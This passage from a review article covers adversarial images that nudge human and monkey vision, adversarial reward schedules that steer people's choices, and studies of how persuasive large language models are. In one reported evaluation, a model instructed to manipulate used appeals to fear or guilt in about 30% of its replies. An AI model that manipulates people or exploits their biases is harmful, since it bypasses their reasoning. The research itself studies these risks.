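The same method can make a picture easier to recognise if the perturbation raises the network's score for the correct label. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) showed people photographs of animals from 16 categories for 17 milliseconds each. Accuracy rose from 75% on the original photographs to 84% on versions with a perturbation of ℓ2 norm 20. Ordinary image enhancement, including automatic adjustment in photo-editing software, did not significantly improve accuracy, even though it changed the pictures more. The robust network's score for the correct label also predicted which unaltered pictures people would find difficult.

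The team then used both findings to teach people unfamiliar categories. Participants learned to distinguish four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion or two kinds of colon tissue, and were told the correct answer after each attempt. In the L-WISE groups, training began with easy, strongly enhanced pictures. The enhancement halved after each block of trials, and harder pictures were gradually added. The final test used randomly chosen, unaltered pictures.

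Average test accuracy was 60% on the moths, compared with 47% for a control group, and 47% on the skin lesions, compared with 38%. The paper reports improvements of 33% to 72% across the three tasks. These figures are increases in the margin above guessing, not percentage points. The L-WISE groups also finished the same number of training trials in 20% to 23% less time.

Enhancement alone raised accuracy to 58% on the moths and 45% on the skin lesions. Showing easier pictures in random order, without enhancement, gave the same accuracies. The full method was not significantly more accurate than either approach alone, so its main added benefit was speed.

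The enhancement results suggest that the perturbations contain useful information about the classes, because people learned something from the enhanced pictures that helped them recognise new, unaltered ones. If the perturbations had only pushed people towards a particular button, the benefit should have disappeared once the pictures were unaltered. On one species of moth, the perturbation enlarged the distinctive spots on the wings. Ilyas and colleagues found something similar with networks, though here the photographs themselves also showed the correct class.

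Talbot and colleagues warn that enhancement can also mislead learners. Strongly enhanced images of harmless moles all tended to become smooth, uniform blobs, which hides how varied real moles are. Most of the skin images came from people with pale skin, so the network might also exaggerate features that are less typical of melanoma on darker skin.

### Steering neurons in monkeys

If these perturbations change what people see, they should also change activity in the visual system. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* tested this in three macaques, with electrodes in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system important for recognising objects. On the first day, the researchers recorded how about ten sites responded to more than 10,000 pictures. Overnight, they fitted a robust ResNet-50 to these responses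 and used it to alter new pictures, aiming to raise activity at chosen sites without affecting the others. The next day, they showed the monkeys the original and altered pictures.

Activity typically moved in the intended direction by 2.7 times the standard deviation of a site's responses to natural pictures. The intended changes were about 2.6 times the size of the unwanted ones. In one example, a site fired between 54 and 294 times per second for the original pictures and averaged 514 for the altered ones. The effect was about as strong when the pictures appeared one after another, as they might during natural eye movements.

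The researchers tailored each perturbation to its picture because the model predicted no net effect from using the same perturbation for every picture. The real effects were smaller than predicted. They suggest that each animal may have peculiarities that no single network can capture, but the network or the way they fitted it to the neurons could also be the cause. They describe the changes to the pictures as nearly imperceptible, but did not test whether the monkeys' perception changed.

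Related work shows why a robust network was a good choice. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with a robust one. Both predicted monkey neurons' responses to natural pictures almost equally well, but only images made with the robust network gave precise control over those neurons. A conference abstract from the *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* reports that images made with adversarially trained networks looked more "shape-like", while those from other networks looked more "texture-like". A network can evidently predict responses to ordinary pictures using features that the neurons do not use, and altering a picture along those features exposes the difference between the network and the neurons.

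### Steering people without sharing their categories

It would be natural to conclude that robust networks divide the world into categories much as people do. A November 2026 paper, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tests this with its 1,008 controversial stimuli. The researchers paired up four robust networks, two convolutional and two transformers. For each pair of networks and each choice of two classes, A and B, they searched for images that minimised

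−log( first network's probability for A ) − log( second network's probability for B )

Because the images came from a generator, they contained object-like forms instead of noise. The eight classes were animals and vehicles, such as golden retriever, lion, race car and container ship. Sixty people chose between the two labels with no time limit, and each image received ten judgements.

On the images made to target them, the four networks matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. An individual's choice matched the majority choice of the other people who saw the image 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the images were not too ambiguous for people to agree on. Even when all ten people gave the same answer, the networks matched it 45.3% to 54.5% of the time.

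Part of this result follows from the design. On every image, one of the two targeted networks must match a person's choice and the other must not, so the average across the four networks has to be about 50%. But individual networks could still have scored far from 50%. In a simulation where people's choices followed one network, that network scored 85.5% to 87.9%. None of the four came close to this in the real experiment.

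Images made to target other networks are a less severe test. On these, the four networks matched people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time, well above chance but below the agreement among people. The 17 other robust networks matched people 60.7% to 73.2% of the time, and the more robust of them did not reliably match people better. However, all of these networks were trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. The experiment did not test networks trained against ℓ2 perturbations, the kind with which Gaziv and colleagues steered people most effectively.

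The two sets of results are compatible, because steering people and sharing their category boundaries require different things. Suppose three features of a picture help to distinguish cats from dogs. Feature a matters to both the network and people, b matters only to the network, and c matters only to people:

network's score for "cat" = a + b

person's score for "cat" = a + c

A positive score means "cat" and a negative score means "dog". A photograph of a dog has a = −2, b = 0 and c = 0, so both scores are −2. An attacker who follows the network's gradient raises a and b equally. The network's score reaches 0 when each has risen by 1, and the person's score reaches 0 when each has risen by 2. The attack works on both, but the person needs twice as large a change, as in the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues.

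If a picture has a = 0, b = 3 and c = −3, the network's score is 3 and the person's is −3, so they confidently disagree. An attacker can steer people if the network and people use enough of the same features. A search for controversial stimuli instead seeks pictures where the shared features favor neither answer and the other features decide. With two networks, each has its own b, while people's answers depend on c, so people agree with each network about half the time.

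Adversarial training does little to remove features like b. It makes a network's output stable close to the training photographs, here within about 4 brightness steps per pixel value, but doesn't directly constrain where the boundaries between categories lie further away. The generated images could fall outside that region. People still mostly agreed about these images, presumably because human visual systems have more in common with one another than with any of the networks.

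*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a similar risk in judging networks only by the images that activate them most strongly. By that standard alone, robust training would seem very effective at aligning a network with human vision. Steering experiments have the same bias because they use the changes the network responds to most strongly, which are likely to include the features it shares with people.

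Individual people may also have their own weaknesses, like feature b in the example. The November 2026 experiment could not test for them because it could target a particular network but not a particular person.

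## How responses to one stimulus vary from person to person

The experiments on people have so far reported averages, and very different groups of people can produce the same average. Three famous stimuli, none designed with a neural network, show how much responses can differ. The Müller-Lyer illusion shifts nearly everyone's judgement in the same direction, a photograph of a dress divided viewers into groups who saw different colours, and a 1997 Pokémon episode left most viewers unharmed but sent hundreds to hospital.

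### Most people shift the same way

The Müller-Lyer illusion, which dates from 1889, consists of two lines of equal length, one with ordinary arrowheads and the other with fins that spread outwards from its ends. The line with the spreading fins looks longer, even to people who have just measured both. *Is visual perception WEIRD?* (Amir and Firestone, 2025) describes an experiment in which the lines looked equal only when the one with arrowheads was about 28% longer.

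Researchers tested the Müller-Lyer illusion on nine children in India who had had dense cataracts from birth. Surgeons replaced the lens in one of each child's eyes, and researchers showed the children several versions of the illusion within hours of uncovering that eye. All nine judged the line with spreading fins to be longer in every version. If they had been guessing, the chance of all nine picking that line in any single version would have been 1 in 512.

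People differ in how strongly they experience the illusion. It also works by touch, with raised lines on paper, and people who are more susceptible to it by sight tend to be more susceptible by touch. Some of the variation between people is therefore stable rather than random.

Whether cultures differ in their susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer illusion is disputed. In the 1960s, Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits tested nearly 2,000 people from 16 groups around the world. The groups' average misjudgement of length ranged from 1.4% to 20.3%, according to the encyclopedia article *Müller-Lyer illusion*. Popular Science's *Are These Lines The Same Height?* reports an average of about 20% in Evanston, Illinois, and no illusion among the Bushmen of southern Africa. *Diachronic Penetrability* (2013) says that most people in some of the societies tested were "virtually immune".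 Segall and colleagues suggested that people learn the illusion by living among rectangular buildings, whose corners resemble the fins on the illusion's lines.

Amir and Firestone argue that culture almost certainly does not create the illusion. Guppies raised in a tank with gravel and plants learned to swim to the longer of two lines, and then also chose the line with spreading fins. In laser scans of natural landscapes, shapes like the line with spreading fins tend to come from physically longer objects, and adding scenes with buildings did not strengthen this pattern. The newly sighted children had barely seen any buildings.

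They also find problems in the 1960s data. Segall and colleagues excluded people who chose the line with spreading fins every time, because such answers might reflect confusion. This and other rules removed more than half the participants in some groups. With everyone included, the Zulu participants scored closer to the Western groups. Most of the non-Western groups lived mainly in rectangular houses, including the Bété of the Ivory Coast, who had one of the lowest scores. A 1905 study in India had found a stronger illusion among the forest-dwelling Urali and Sholaga than among English participants.

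These objections seriously weaken the explanation based on buildings but do not show that the illusion is equally strong everywhere. A low group average could mean that everyone sees a weak illusion, or that some people see a strong one and others see none. Even the lowest average in the 1960s data was in the usual direction, so the dispute is mainly about the size of the effect.

### Viewers split into camps

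In February 2015, a photograph of a blue and black striped dress spread online because people could not agree on its colours. When Rosa Lafer-Sousa, Katherine Hermann and Bevil Conway asked 1,401 people what they saw, 57% said blue and black, 30% said white and gold, 11% said blue and brown, and 2% said something else.

The usual explanation for the disagreement over the dress is that the visual system corrects for the colour of the light, and the photograph gives few clues about the light. People who assume that the dress is in bluish shadow discount the blue and see white and gold. Those who assume warm artificial light tend to see blue and black. Averaging these answers would give an intermediate colour that hardly anyone reported.

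Responses can also divide by population. In the Coffer illusion, people can see either rectangles or circles. *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion* reports that 97% of participants from the US and UK saw only rectangles or saw rectangles first, while 96% of Himba people from traditional villages in Namibia saw only circles or saw circles first. According to blue News (2025), 81% of the US and UK participants saw only rectangles and none saw only circles, while 48% of the villagers saw only circles and fewer than 2% saw only rectangles. About half of the villagers could therefore see both shapes but noticed the circles first.

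Within each population, nearly everyone responded the same way, but in an audience drawn equally from both, about half would see rectangles first. A researcher who knew only that average could not tell whether the two populations differed or each person responded at random.

The research team suggests that people's surroundings explain the difference, since traditional Himba villages tend to have round huts. The difference is large, but this explanation is less certain because the groups probably also differ in schooling and in their experience with pictures and screens. *Beyond Muller-Lyer* compares people in the US and UK with residents of a Namibian town and of rural villages on a wider range of illusions. It reports "profound differences", including in how people perceive partly hidden shapes, and presents them as evidence against Amir and Firestone's view that culture plays only a limited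 role in vision. Both sides could be partly right if an illusion is innate but culture influences which of two possible shapes people notice first.

### A few people react severely

On 16 December 1997, an episode of the Pokémon cartoon on Japanese television showed red and blue flashes at about 12 per second for several seconds. Ambulances took 685 viewers to hospital, most of them children, and many had seizures. An estimated 4.6 million households had watched the episode, so ambulances took about one viewer to hospital for every 6,700 households.

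Flashing light can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy, which affects roughly one person in 4,000 and is more common in children and teenagers. Many people learn they have it only when they have a seizure. After a Pokémon episode with flashing lights aired in Japan in 1997, some children had seizures, and thousands of others later reported milder symptoms, such as headaches. Benjamin Radford and Robert Bartholomew argued in 2001 that anxiety and news coverage explained many of these reports. If so, the responses were not independent, because some children reacted to what they had heard about others.

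Average effects are a poor guide to the risk of rare, strong reactions. Suppose a picture always determined how one person in 4,000 chose between two options and had no effect on anyone else. The average would rise from 50% to 50.0125%, and detecting the change reliably would take over 100 million judgements. A sample of 389 people, as in Experiment 4 of Veerabadran and colleagues, would have about a 9% chance of including one such person, so experiments of this size could easily miss a rare reaction. There is no evidence that adversarial images cause seizures, and faint changes to a still picture are very different from intense flashing.

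### What an average of 52% can mean

In Experiment 4, people compared two altered versions of the same photograph. When the changes were smallest, 52% of their choices were for the version the networks favoured. This figure estimates the average of each person's probability of choosing that version, and many different sets of individual probabilities have the same average.

The table shows three possibilities. Spread is the standard deviation between people, in percentage points. The last column assumes each person judges 24 pairs, so it also includes chance variation.

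| How people respond | Average | Spread in pᵢ | Spread in scores on 24 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses the favoured version 52% of the time | 52% | 0 | 10 |
| 4% of people always choose it, and the rest choose at random | 52% | 10 | 14 |
| Half choose it 72% of the time, and half choose it 32% of the time | 52% | 20 | 22 |

An experimenter cannot distinguish between these cases with one answer from each person, because all three would produce the same result, with 52% of answers favouring the same version. The experimenter has to test the same people repeatedly and see whether scores differ from person to person by more than chance would explain.

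Detecting the average shift is simpler, but it still takes a lot of data. A common standard is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real effect when random guessing would produce a false alarm 5% of the time. The number of independent judgements needed is

n = ( (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.52 × 0.48)) / 0.02 )² ≈ 4,900

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the false-alarm rate and the power, and 0.02 is the shift. For a shift of 5 points, about 780 judgements would be enough. Veerabadran and colleagues had about 9,300 judgements at the smallest size, from 389 people who each judged about 24 pairs. Judgements by the same person are not fully independent, but the sample was still large enough to detect the effect.

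Small shifts can add up over many choices. If a million people each choose between two options at random, about 500,000 will pick each one. If an image raises the rate for one option to 52%, about 20,000 more people will pick it, while chance alone would typically change the total by only about 500. The increase would be the same if 4% of people always followed the image and the rest still chose at random, because half of those 40,000 people would have picked the favoured option anyway.

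This calculation holds only where people are otherwise indifferent. The experiment created indifference on purpose by showing the same object twice. Most real choices involve preferences, habits or information that matter much more than a faint pattern.

A standard model of choice gives a rough idea of how quickly the effect could shrink. A shift from 50% to 52% multiplies the odds of choosing the favoured option by 0.52/0.48, or about 1.083. If 95% of people would choose that option anyway, the same multiplier raises the rate to only about 95.4%, which changes about 3,700 choices in a million. If 99% would choose it anyway, fewer than 800 in a million change. Nobody has tested whether adversarial images follow this model.

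### Which pattern the adversarial images follow

Veerabadran and colleagues do not report how pᵢ varied between people, but their statistics allow a rough check. When they compared perturbations from two types of network, people chose the version favoured by the self-attention networks 52.5% of the time. The test statistic t was 5.98 for 381 people. It equals the average shift divided by its standard error, which is the spread in scores divided by √N, so

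spread = shift × √N / t = 2.5 × √381 / 5.98 ≈ 8 points

If 5% of people always followed the perturbation and everyone else guessed, the average would also be 52.5%. But the spread in pᵢ would be about 11 points, and luck would increase the spread in scores further. The observed spread is too small for that, and too small for two equal groups at 62.5% and 42.5%, which would give a spread of at least 10 points. Smaller differences between people are still possible, such as a quarter of people at 60% and the rest at 50%.

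The effect therefore looks more like a weak Müller-Lyer illusion than like the dress or the Pokémon broadcast. The larger perturbations made with robust networks fit this pattern even more clearly, since they changed about 90% of people's answers.

However, this check uses each person's average over many pictures, so it could miss camps that form differently on each picture. One person might follow the perturbation on a picture of a bus and resist it on a picture of an omelette, while another does the reverse. Both could have the same average. It helps to separate three parts of the effect of picture j on person i:

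shiftᵢⱼ = sⱼ + bᵢ + cᵢⱼ

Here sⱼ is the picture's effect on people in general, bᵢ is how much more or less susceptible the person is than average, and cᵢⱼ is that person's particular reaction to that picture. Suppose a picture has sⱼ = 2 points, and two people of average susceptibility have particular reactions of +6 and −6. One shifts 8 points towards the favoured answer and the other shifts 4 points away from it, so their average shift is 2 points towards it. Averaging over many people mainly shows sⱼ, and averaging over many pictures mainly shows a person's susceptibility, but neither average reveals cᵢⱼ.

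Veerabadran and colleagues have some evidence that sⱼ is real for particular pictures. They found images that influenced non-overlapping groups of people to varying degrees. If these images had scored well in one group only by luck, their scores should have returned to the usual level in the next. The researchers do not report in the main text how many images had this effect, so such images may be a minority.

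The team also checked whether a few unusual pictures caused the whole effect in Experiment 4. The pictures' average scores were consistent with a bell-shaped distribution in almost all conditions, with no sign of outliers. This is weak evidence about the exact distribution, because each pair received only about 24 judgements. With so few, chance alone would spread the scores by about 10 points and make them look roughly bell-shaped.

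Veerabadran and colleagues write that their experiments "may suggest" that even if the influence on each person is weak, "the effect at a population level can be reliable". The average shift supports this for the people they tested. But all the participants were in North America, and the researchers collected no data on age or sex, which they say might affect susceptibility. Given the results with the Coffer illusion, it would be risky to assume that the same pictures sway people everywhere.

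### Images fitted to individual people

Measuring how a response depends on the person requires many judgements from each person, preferably of pictures that people see differently. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with ambiguous handwritten digits in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*. They generated the digits with a diffusion model, which makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. At each step, they also adjusted the image to make it ambiguous to one or two digit-recognition networks.

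One method made a single network undecided between two digits. For a 3 and a 7, it lowered

−½ log p(3) − ½ log p(7)

where p is the network's probability for each digit. The result is lowest, at about 0.69, when both probabilities are 50%. If the network gives one digit 90% and the other 10%, it rises to about 1.20. The other method made controversial stimuli, which one network confidently read as a 3 and another as a 7. A further model, trained on people's judgements of whether an image was a digit at all, helped to keep the images recognisable.

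The team recruited 400 people online and asked each to identify 500 images as digits from 0 to 9, with no time limit. They excluded 154 people who got fewer than 70% of a set of easy digits right. That left 246 people, 116,715 answers and 19,943 images.

For nearly 80% of the images, people mainly answered with one or both of the intended digits. Some pairs of digits were much easier to blend than others. More than 35% of the images meant to divide people between 1 and 7 did so, compared with fewer than 3% of those for 1 and 8. Wei and colleagues counted an image as dividing people if the two intended digits received at least 80% of the answers and each received at least 10%. With an average of about six answers per image, one person disagreeing with five others was enough to meet this standard. Some of these disagreements could be slips, especially since so many participants had failed the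 easy digits.

The more useful test is whether a model can predict a particular person's answers. The team first retrained the networks on the whole group's answers, then made a copy for each person and trained it further on that person's answers. They tested the models on answers held back from training. Training on the group's answers raised accuracy on the ambiguous images by about 20 percentage points, and training on the individual's answers added about 5 more. The individual training improved predictions for 241 of the 246 people and made them slightly worse for the other five.

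This gain is good evidence of stable personal differences, because random slips on some images would not help predict answers on others. The gain came mostly from the images on which people disagreed most. But the differences may not all be in what people saw. Someone who tends to answer 9 when unsure between 4 and 9 would also be easier to predict.

Wei and colleagues also used each person's model to predict everyone else's answers. People fell into eight clusters, and the models predicted answers better within a cluster than outside it. The researchers suggest that culture or education might explain the clusters, but they did not test this.

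The team then tried to make images that two particular people would classify differently. Eighteen new participants came to the laboratory in groups of three, and pairing everyone within each group gave 18 pairs. Each participant first judged 500 images, and the team fitted a model to each person. For each pair, the team then made about 180 images that one person's model classified as one digit and the other's as another.

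Wei and colleagues counted an image as a success if the two people each chose a different one of the two intended digits. The success rate was about 3 percentage points higher than for first-round images. Among the successes, the share in which each person chose the digit meant for them rose by about 12 points.

The personal models therefore did little to increase disagreement. They were better at predicting who would choose which digit, but still far from perfect. If each person had originally chosen the intended digit in half of the successes, as expected by chance, a rise of 12 points would bring the share to 62%. In the other 38%, each person would still choose the digit intended for the other. The evidence is also weaker than 18 separate pairs would provide, because each person belonged to two pairs.

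### How large the personal part is

In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to facial expressions. They generated faces for which a network's output was split between two emotions, such as anger and fear. Participants saw each face for 200 milliseconds and chose among six emotions. Of 100 participants, 66 passed the attention checks, which left 22,450 answers to 1,678 images.

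Deng and colleagues report that personal fitting improved accuracy over the group model by an average of 3 percentage points, though the gains for their three networks were 2.5, 3.5 and 1 points, which average about 2.3. Wei and colleagues repeated their prediction experiment with generated images of animals in nine categories. The table compares the three results in percentage points of accuracy.

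| Images | Gain from fitting to the group | Further gain from fitting to each person |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | About 20 | About 5 |
| Animals | About 4 | About 2 |
| Facial expressions | 5 to 35, depending on the network | 1 to 3.5, depending on the network |

Fitting to the group helped more than fitting to the individual in all three cases, which suggests that people share much of their response to ambiguous images. Anyone who wants to sway a large audience can use this shared part without knowing anything about individual viewers. Wei and colleagues needed hundreds of judgements from each person before they could use the part specific to that person.

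But these gains do not measure the shared and personal parts exactly. The gain from group fitting depends partly on how badly the original network predicted people's answers. The network that gained 35 points on faces started with more room for improvement than the one that gained 5. The personal gain may be too low, because a few hundred answers are not much for training a network. A model trained on thousands of answers from one person might predict that person considerably better.

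All of these images were also ambiguous by design, so they leave more room for personal differences than ordinary photographs do. When people judged the controversial stimuli in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, an individual's choice matched the majority choice of the other viewers 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Researchers could estimate how much of the remaining disagreement comes from stable personal differences rather than random variation by showing people the same images some weeks later and checking how often they repeat their answers.

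## Whether one message for everyone works as well as one fitted to each person

Fitting a model to each viewer, rather than only to the group, only slightly improved predictions of how people read ambiguous images. Anyone trying to influence choices or beliefs must similarly decide whether to send everyone the same message or adapt it to each person, which takes more effort and may not work much better.

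Ordinary persuasion is not an adversarial example in the strict sense. A speech in favour of a tax cut isn't a small change to an existing input, and a listener who changes sides has not necessarily made a mistake, because people who agree on the facts may still disagree about the tax. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) instead classify influence by its method. They call influence rational persuasion if it offers evidence that a person can examine, and manipulation if it bypasses the person's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias.

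Simple choice tasks come closer to the strict definition, because the experimenter can set a neutral baseline and limit what the attacker may change.

### An opponent trained on a model of people

In the main task of *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020), a person chooses 100 times between two squares and earns one cent whenever the chosen square pays out. Before each choice, a program called the adversary sets which squares will pay. It is designed to make the person favour one square, the target, but it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each. This constraint limits the adversary as the bound ξ limits changes to images.

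Training the adversary against people would have taken far too many games, so the team first trained a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of past events, to predict the choices of 484 people who had played without an adversary. The adversary then learned by trial and error against this network, scoring a point each time the network chose the target. In effect, the network was the substitute model in a transfer attack.

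When 157 new people played against the adversary, they chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the network. The adversary usually began with a run of rewards on the target. Once a person had settled on the target, the adversary used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to find them. Some people tended to return to the target after trying the other square once without a reward, so the adversary placed a reward there just as they left.

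Everyone faced the same program but not the same input. If π is the adversary's policy, then

rewards for person i on trial t = π( person i's choices and rewards so far )

The function π is the same for everyone, but two people who choose differently will see different rewards, whereas a universal perturbation v is itself the same for everyone.

The policy's success also depended on how its opponents learned. Dezfouli and colleagues trained a second adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates each option's value from past rewards. Q-learners facing this adversary chose the target 73.4% of the time, while the network that imitated people chose it only 58.1% of the time. When Q-learners faced the adversary trained for people, they chose the target 55.2% of the time.

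A second task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a person received 20 units and could invest some with the adversary. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to pay back. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first, cut its repayments once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than a partner who repaid at random. Another version, trained to equalise the two players' earnings, narrowed the gap between them. A fixed schedule of high and then low repayments might have worked nearly as well as the first adversary, but the team did not test one.

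Only the third task used an adversary that ignored the person's behaviour. People had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The rare shapes made up 10% of the 350 trials. The adversary could only choose when they appeared, and it placed more of them towards the end, when people make more mistakes. The 139 people who faced it made an average of 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. This adversary is closer to a universal perturbation, although the order still varied randomly from person to person. The effect was small, but the tasks are too different to show whether the first task's effect was larger because its adversary reacted to each person.

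### Fixed and adaptive rewards in the same task

In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) invited researchers to a competition that provided that comparison. Entrants designed reward schedules for the same task, with two options, 100 choices and 25 rewards per option. They could submit a fixed schedule, written in advance for everyone, or an adaptive one that responded to each person's choices.

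A designer can always make an adaptive schedule behave like a fixed one by ignoring the person's choices, so the best adaptive schedule cannot do worse than the best fixed one, provided that the designer has an accurate model of how people choose. Dan and Loewenstein illustrated this by simulating a Q-learner. The table shows the percentage of the time it chose the target.

| Model used to design the schedule | Fixed schedule | Adaptive schedule |
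|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (correct) | 64 | 70 |
| A different model of choice (wrong) | 53 | 52 |

A simple schedule designed by intuition, which put the target option's rewards first and the other option's last, reached 55%. Adapting to the learner did not improve results when the model was wrong.

The organisers then tested the entries on 3,521 people, each of whom faced one schedule. The winner was an adaptive algorithm called RaCaS, which Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. Its two versions led people to choose the target an average of 69.8% of the time. The 95% confidence intervals for their leads over the best fixed schedule were 3 to 8 and 2 to 7 percentage points, which puts that schedule at about 65%. According to *Behind RaCaS*, the winning team's account, their own best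 fixed schedule reached about 64%. The best fixed schedule therefore shifted choices about three quarters as much as the best adaptive one, without adjusting to the individual.

RaCaS relies on the fact that people like patterns. It rewards every second choice of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth, and stops the pattern if the person tries the other option. It has no information about a person except their choices so far. People who faced RaCaS won about 25 rewards on average, no more than they would have by choosing at random. Those who split their choices fairly evenly between the two options won 28, compared with 24.6 for the rest, so a strong preference probably cost people a few cents.

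The competition left some doubt about whether a designer needs a mathematical model of human choice. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein conclude that designs based on such models were the most successful (*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, 2025). But RaCaS came from an informal observation that players enjoyed working out the logic, and Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that it beat every other entry. The two rankings may cover different sets of entries.

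### Generic and personalised messages

Language models make it easy to write a different message for every reader. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested whether this makes messages more persuasive, in an experiment with 8,587 people and four political issues. Their web application added each person's demographic and political details to GPT-4's instructions and produced a message on the spot. According to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), messages tailored with up to nine personal attributes were no more effective on average than a well-written generic message. In a University of Oxford statement (2024), Margetts said the finding challenged technology leaders' grand claims about microtargeting.

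Other studies also found little or no benefit from fitting messages to each person. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) covers an earlier experiment in which a model wrote arguments while playing supporters of different political parties. The arguments were persuasive overall, but matching the model's political stance to the reader's made no difference. Akbulut and colleagues describe a large 2025 study of conversations with language models, in which personalisation had only small effects and the amount of factual information mattered more.

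Tailoring sometimes helps. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes experiments in which messages that ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles were generally more persuasive than generic ones, especially for traits such as openness and extraversion. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of donation appeals. Personalised appeals raised more than generic ones only in the second study, and appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person consistently raised less than generic ones.

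This penalty for a wrong guess may help explain the mixed results. Suppose a generic message shifts everyone by 4 points, while a tailored one shifts a person by 6 points if the guess about them is right and by 0 if it is wrong. The tailored messages then produce a larger average shift only if more than two thirds of the guesses are right. With 60% correct guesses, the average is 3.6 points, slightly worse than the generic message, even though people do differ. According to the University of Oxford statement, even the leading models of the time could not always reproduce the range of opinions within narrow demographic groups.

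Some of the evidence for personalisation compares messages that also differ in whether a person or a language model wrote them. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a trial in which participants debated either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents had personal information about the participants. According to *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had this information. That result alone does not show that the information helped, because language models often write more persuasively than people even without it.

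Using a larger model does not make an untargeted message much more persuasive either. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) used 24 language models to write 720 untargeted messages on ten US political issues and tested them on 25,982 people. The leading models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Most of the larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, which leaves little room for improvement once a model can do both. The result applies to single written messages, not to conversations in which a model can answer objections.

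### Differences between countries and subjects

A message that persuades people in one country may fail in another. Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In conversations of at least five exchanges, the model argued for one side on a public policy, on how to divide an imaginary sum between two investment funds, or on which of two invented food supplements to choose. A control group read cards with one-sided arguments instead. The team then recorded changes in people's views and whether they would take steps such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

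The model had the most influence on investments, less on policy and the least on supplements. In the investment task, people who talked to it were more likely than those who read the cards to move to the other side of the scale, and more likely to stake real bonus money on their choice. In the supplement task, one version of the model strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did. This weak result may be partly due to the cards, which were unusually persuasive in that task, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from focus groups.

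Outcomes differed between countries on every measure and subject. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while most comparisons between the UK and the US showed no significant difference. People in India were more likely to commit to action on policy and supplements, but their views strengthened less often. These comparisons do not subtract each country's response to the cards, so they may partly reflect how readily people in each country change their answers or sign petitions in general. The policies also differed between countries. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that an effect measured in one country will hold elsewhere.

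With explicit instructions to use manipulative techniques, the model used at least one, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, in 30.3% of its replies on policy. The share was 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive. Yet on policy, the two versions influenced people about equally. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs, and attacks on other groups with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have used some techniques more often on people who were already resisting.

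The study did not compare personalised messages with generic ones. Conversations usually worked better than the cards. This may be because a conversation adapts to what a person says, but it also takes longer and can include more information.

### How far such influence could go

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on the experiments with pictures altered towards "cat" or "truck", fears that personalised influence could become much stronger. In his talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, he imagines an AI that uses his past online activity to generate video, sound and text for his particular brain, and says "I wouldn't stand a chance" against it. He sees the small effect of altered images on people as a hint that attackers' strong control over neural networks may partly carry over to human brains.

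In an online discussion of a science-fiction story about patterns that take over people's minds, one reader argued instead that an input that works on very differently built minds must use features shared by anyone good at making sense of pictures, rather than a quirk of one brain. Because those features are useful for seeing, the reader said, an attacker can use them to make something look like a cat, but not to make a viewer carry out arbitrary commands. The reader added that a picture affects behaviour mainly through what it appears to show, which is far less information than the eye takes in. Another participant replied that the eye takes in so much information that a capable enough designer might still find a way around this limit.

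In the experiments with robust networks, the perturbations that changed most people's answers contained recognisable parts of the target, which fits the argument about shared features. But much fainter changes also shifted people's choices slightly, so a feature can be useful even if people can't notice or check it.

A useful feature also doesn't guarantee a harmless result. Looking for patterns is usually sensible, yet RaCaS used this habit to steer people towards an option that was no better than the other. Generous repayments are normally a sign that a partner can be trusted, and the selfish adversary in the trust game exploited this. The argument is therefore more convincing about what kinds of behaviour an input can produce than about how much harm it can do. In all of these experiments, people chose among options the researchers gave them, often with little reason to prefer one. None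 tested whether an input could make people act against a strong preference or do something they would never have considered.

The image experiments show a weakness that many people share, but they only weakly support the personal part of Sohl-Dickstein's fear, because the researchers made the pictures without any information about the viewers. When researchers did adapt to individuals, the gains were modest, about 5 points in the reward competition and nothing on average in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment. However, RaCaS had at most 99 earlier choices to use, and GPT-4 had only a few questionnaire answers. Sohl-Dickstein worries about systems that have years of data on a person and can keep testing what works on them, and none of these experiments tested such a system.

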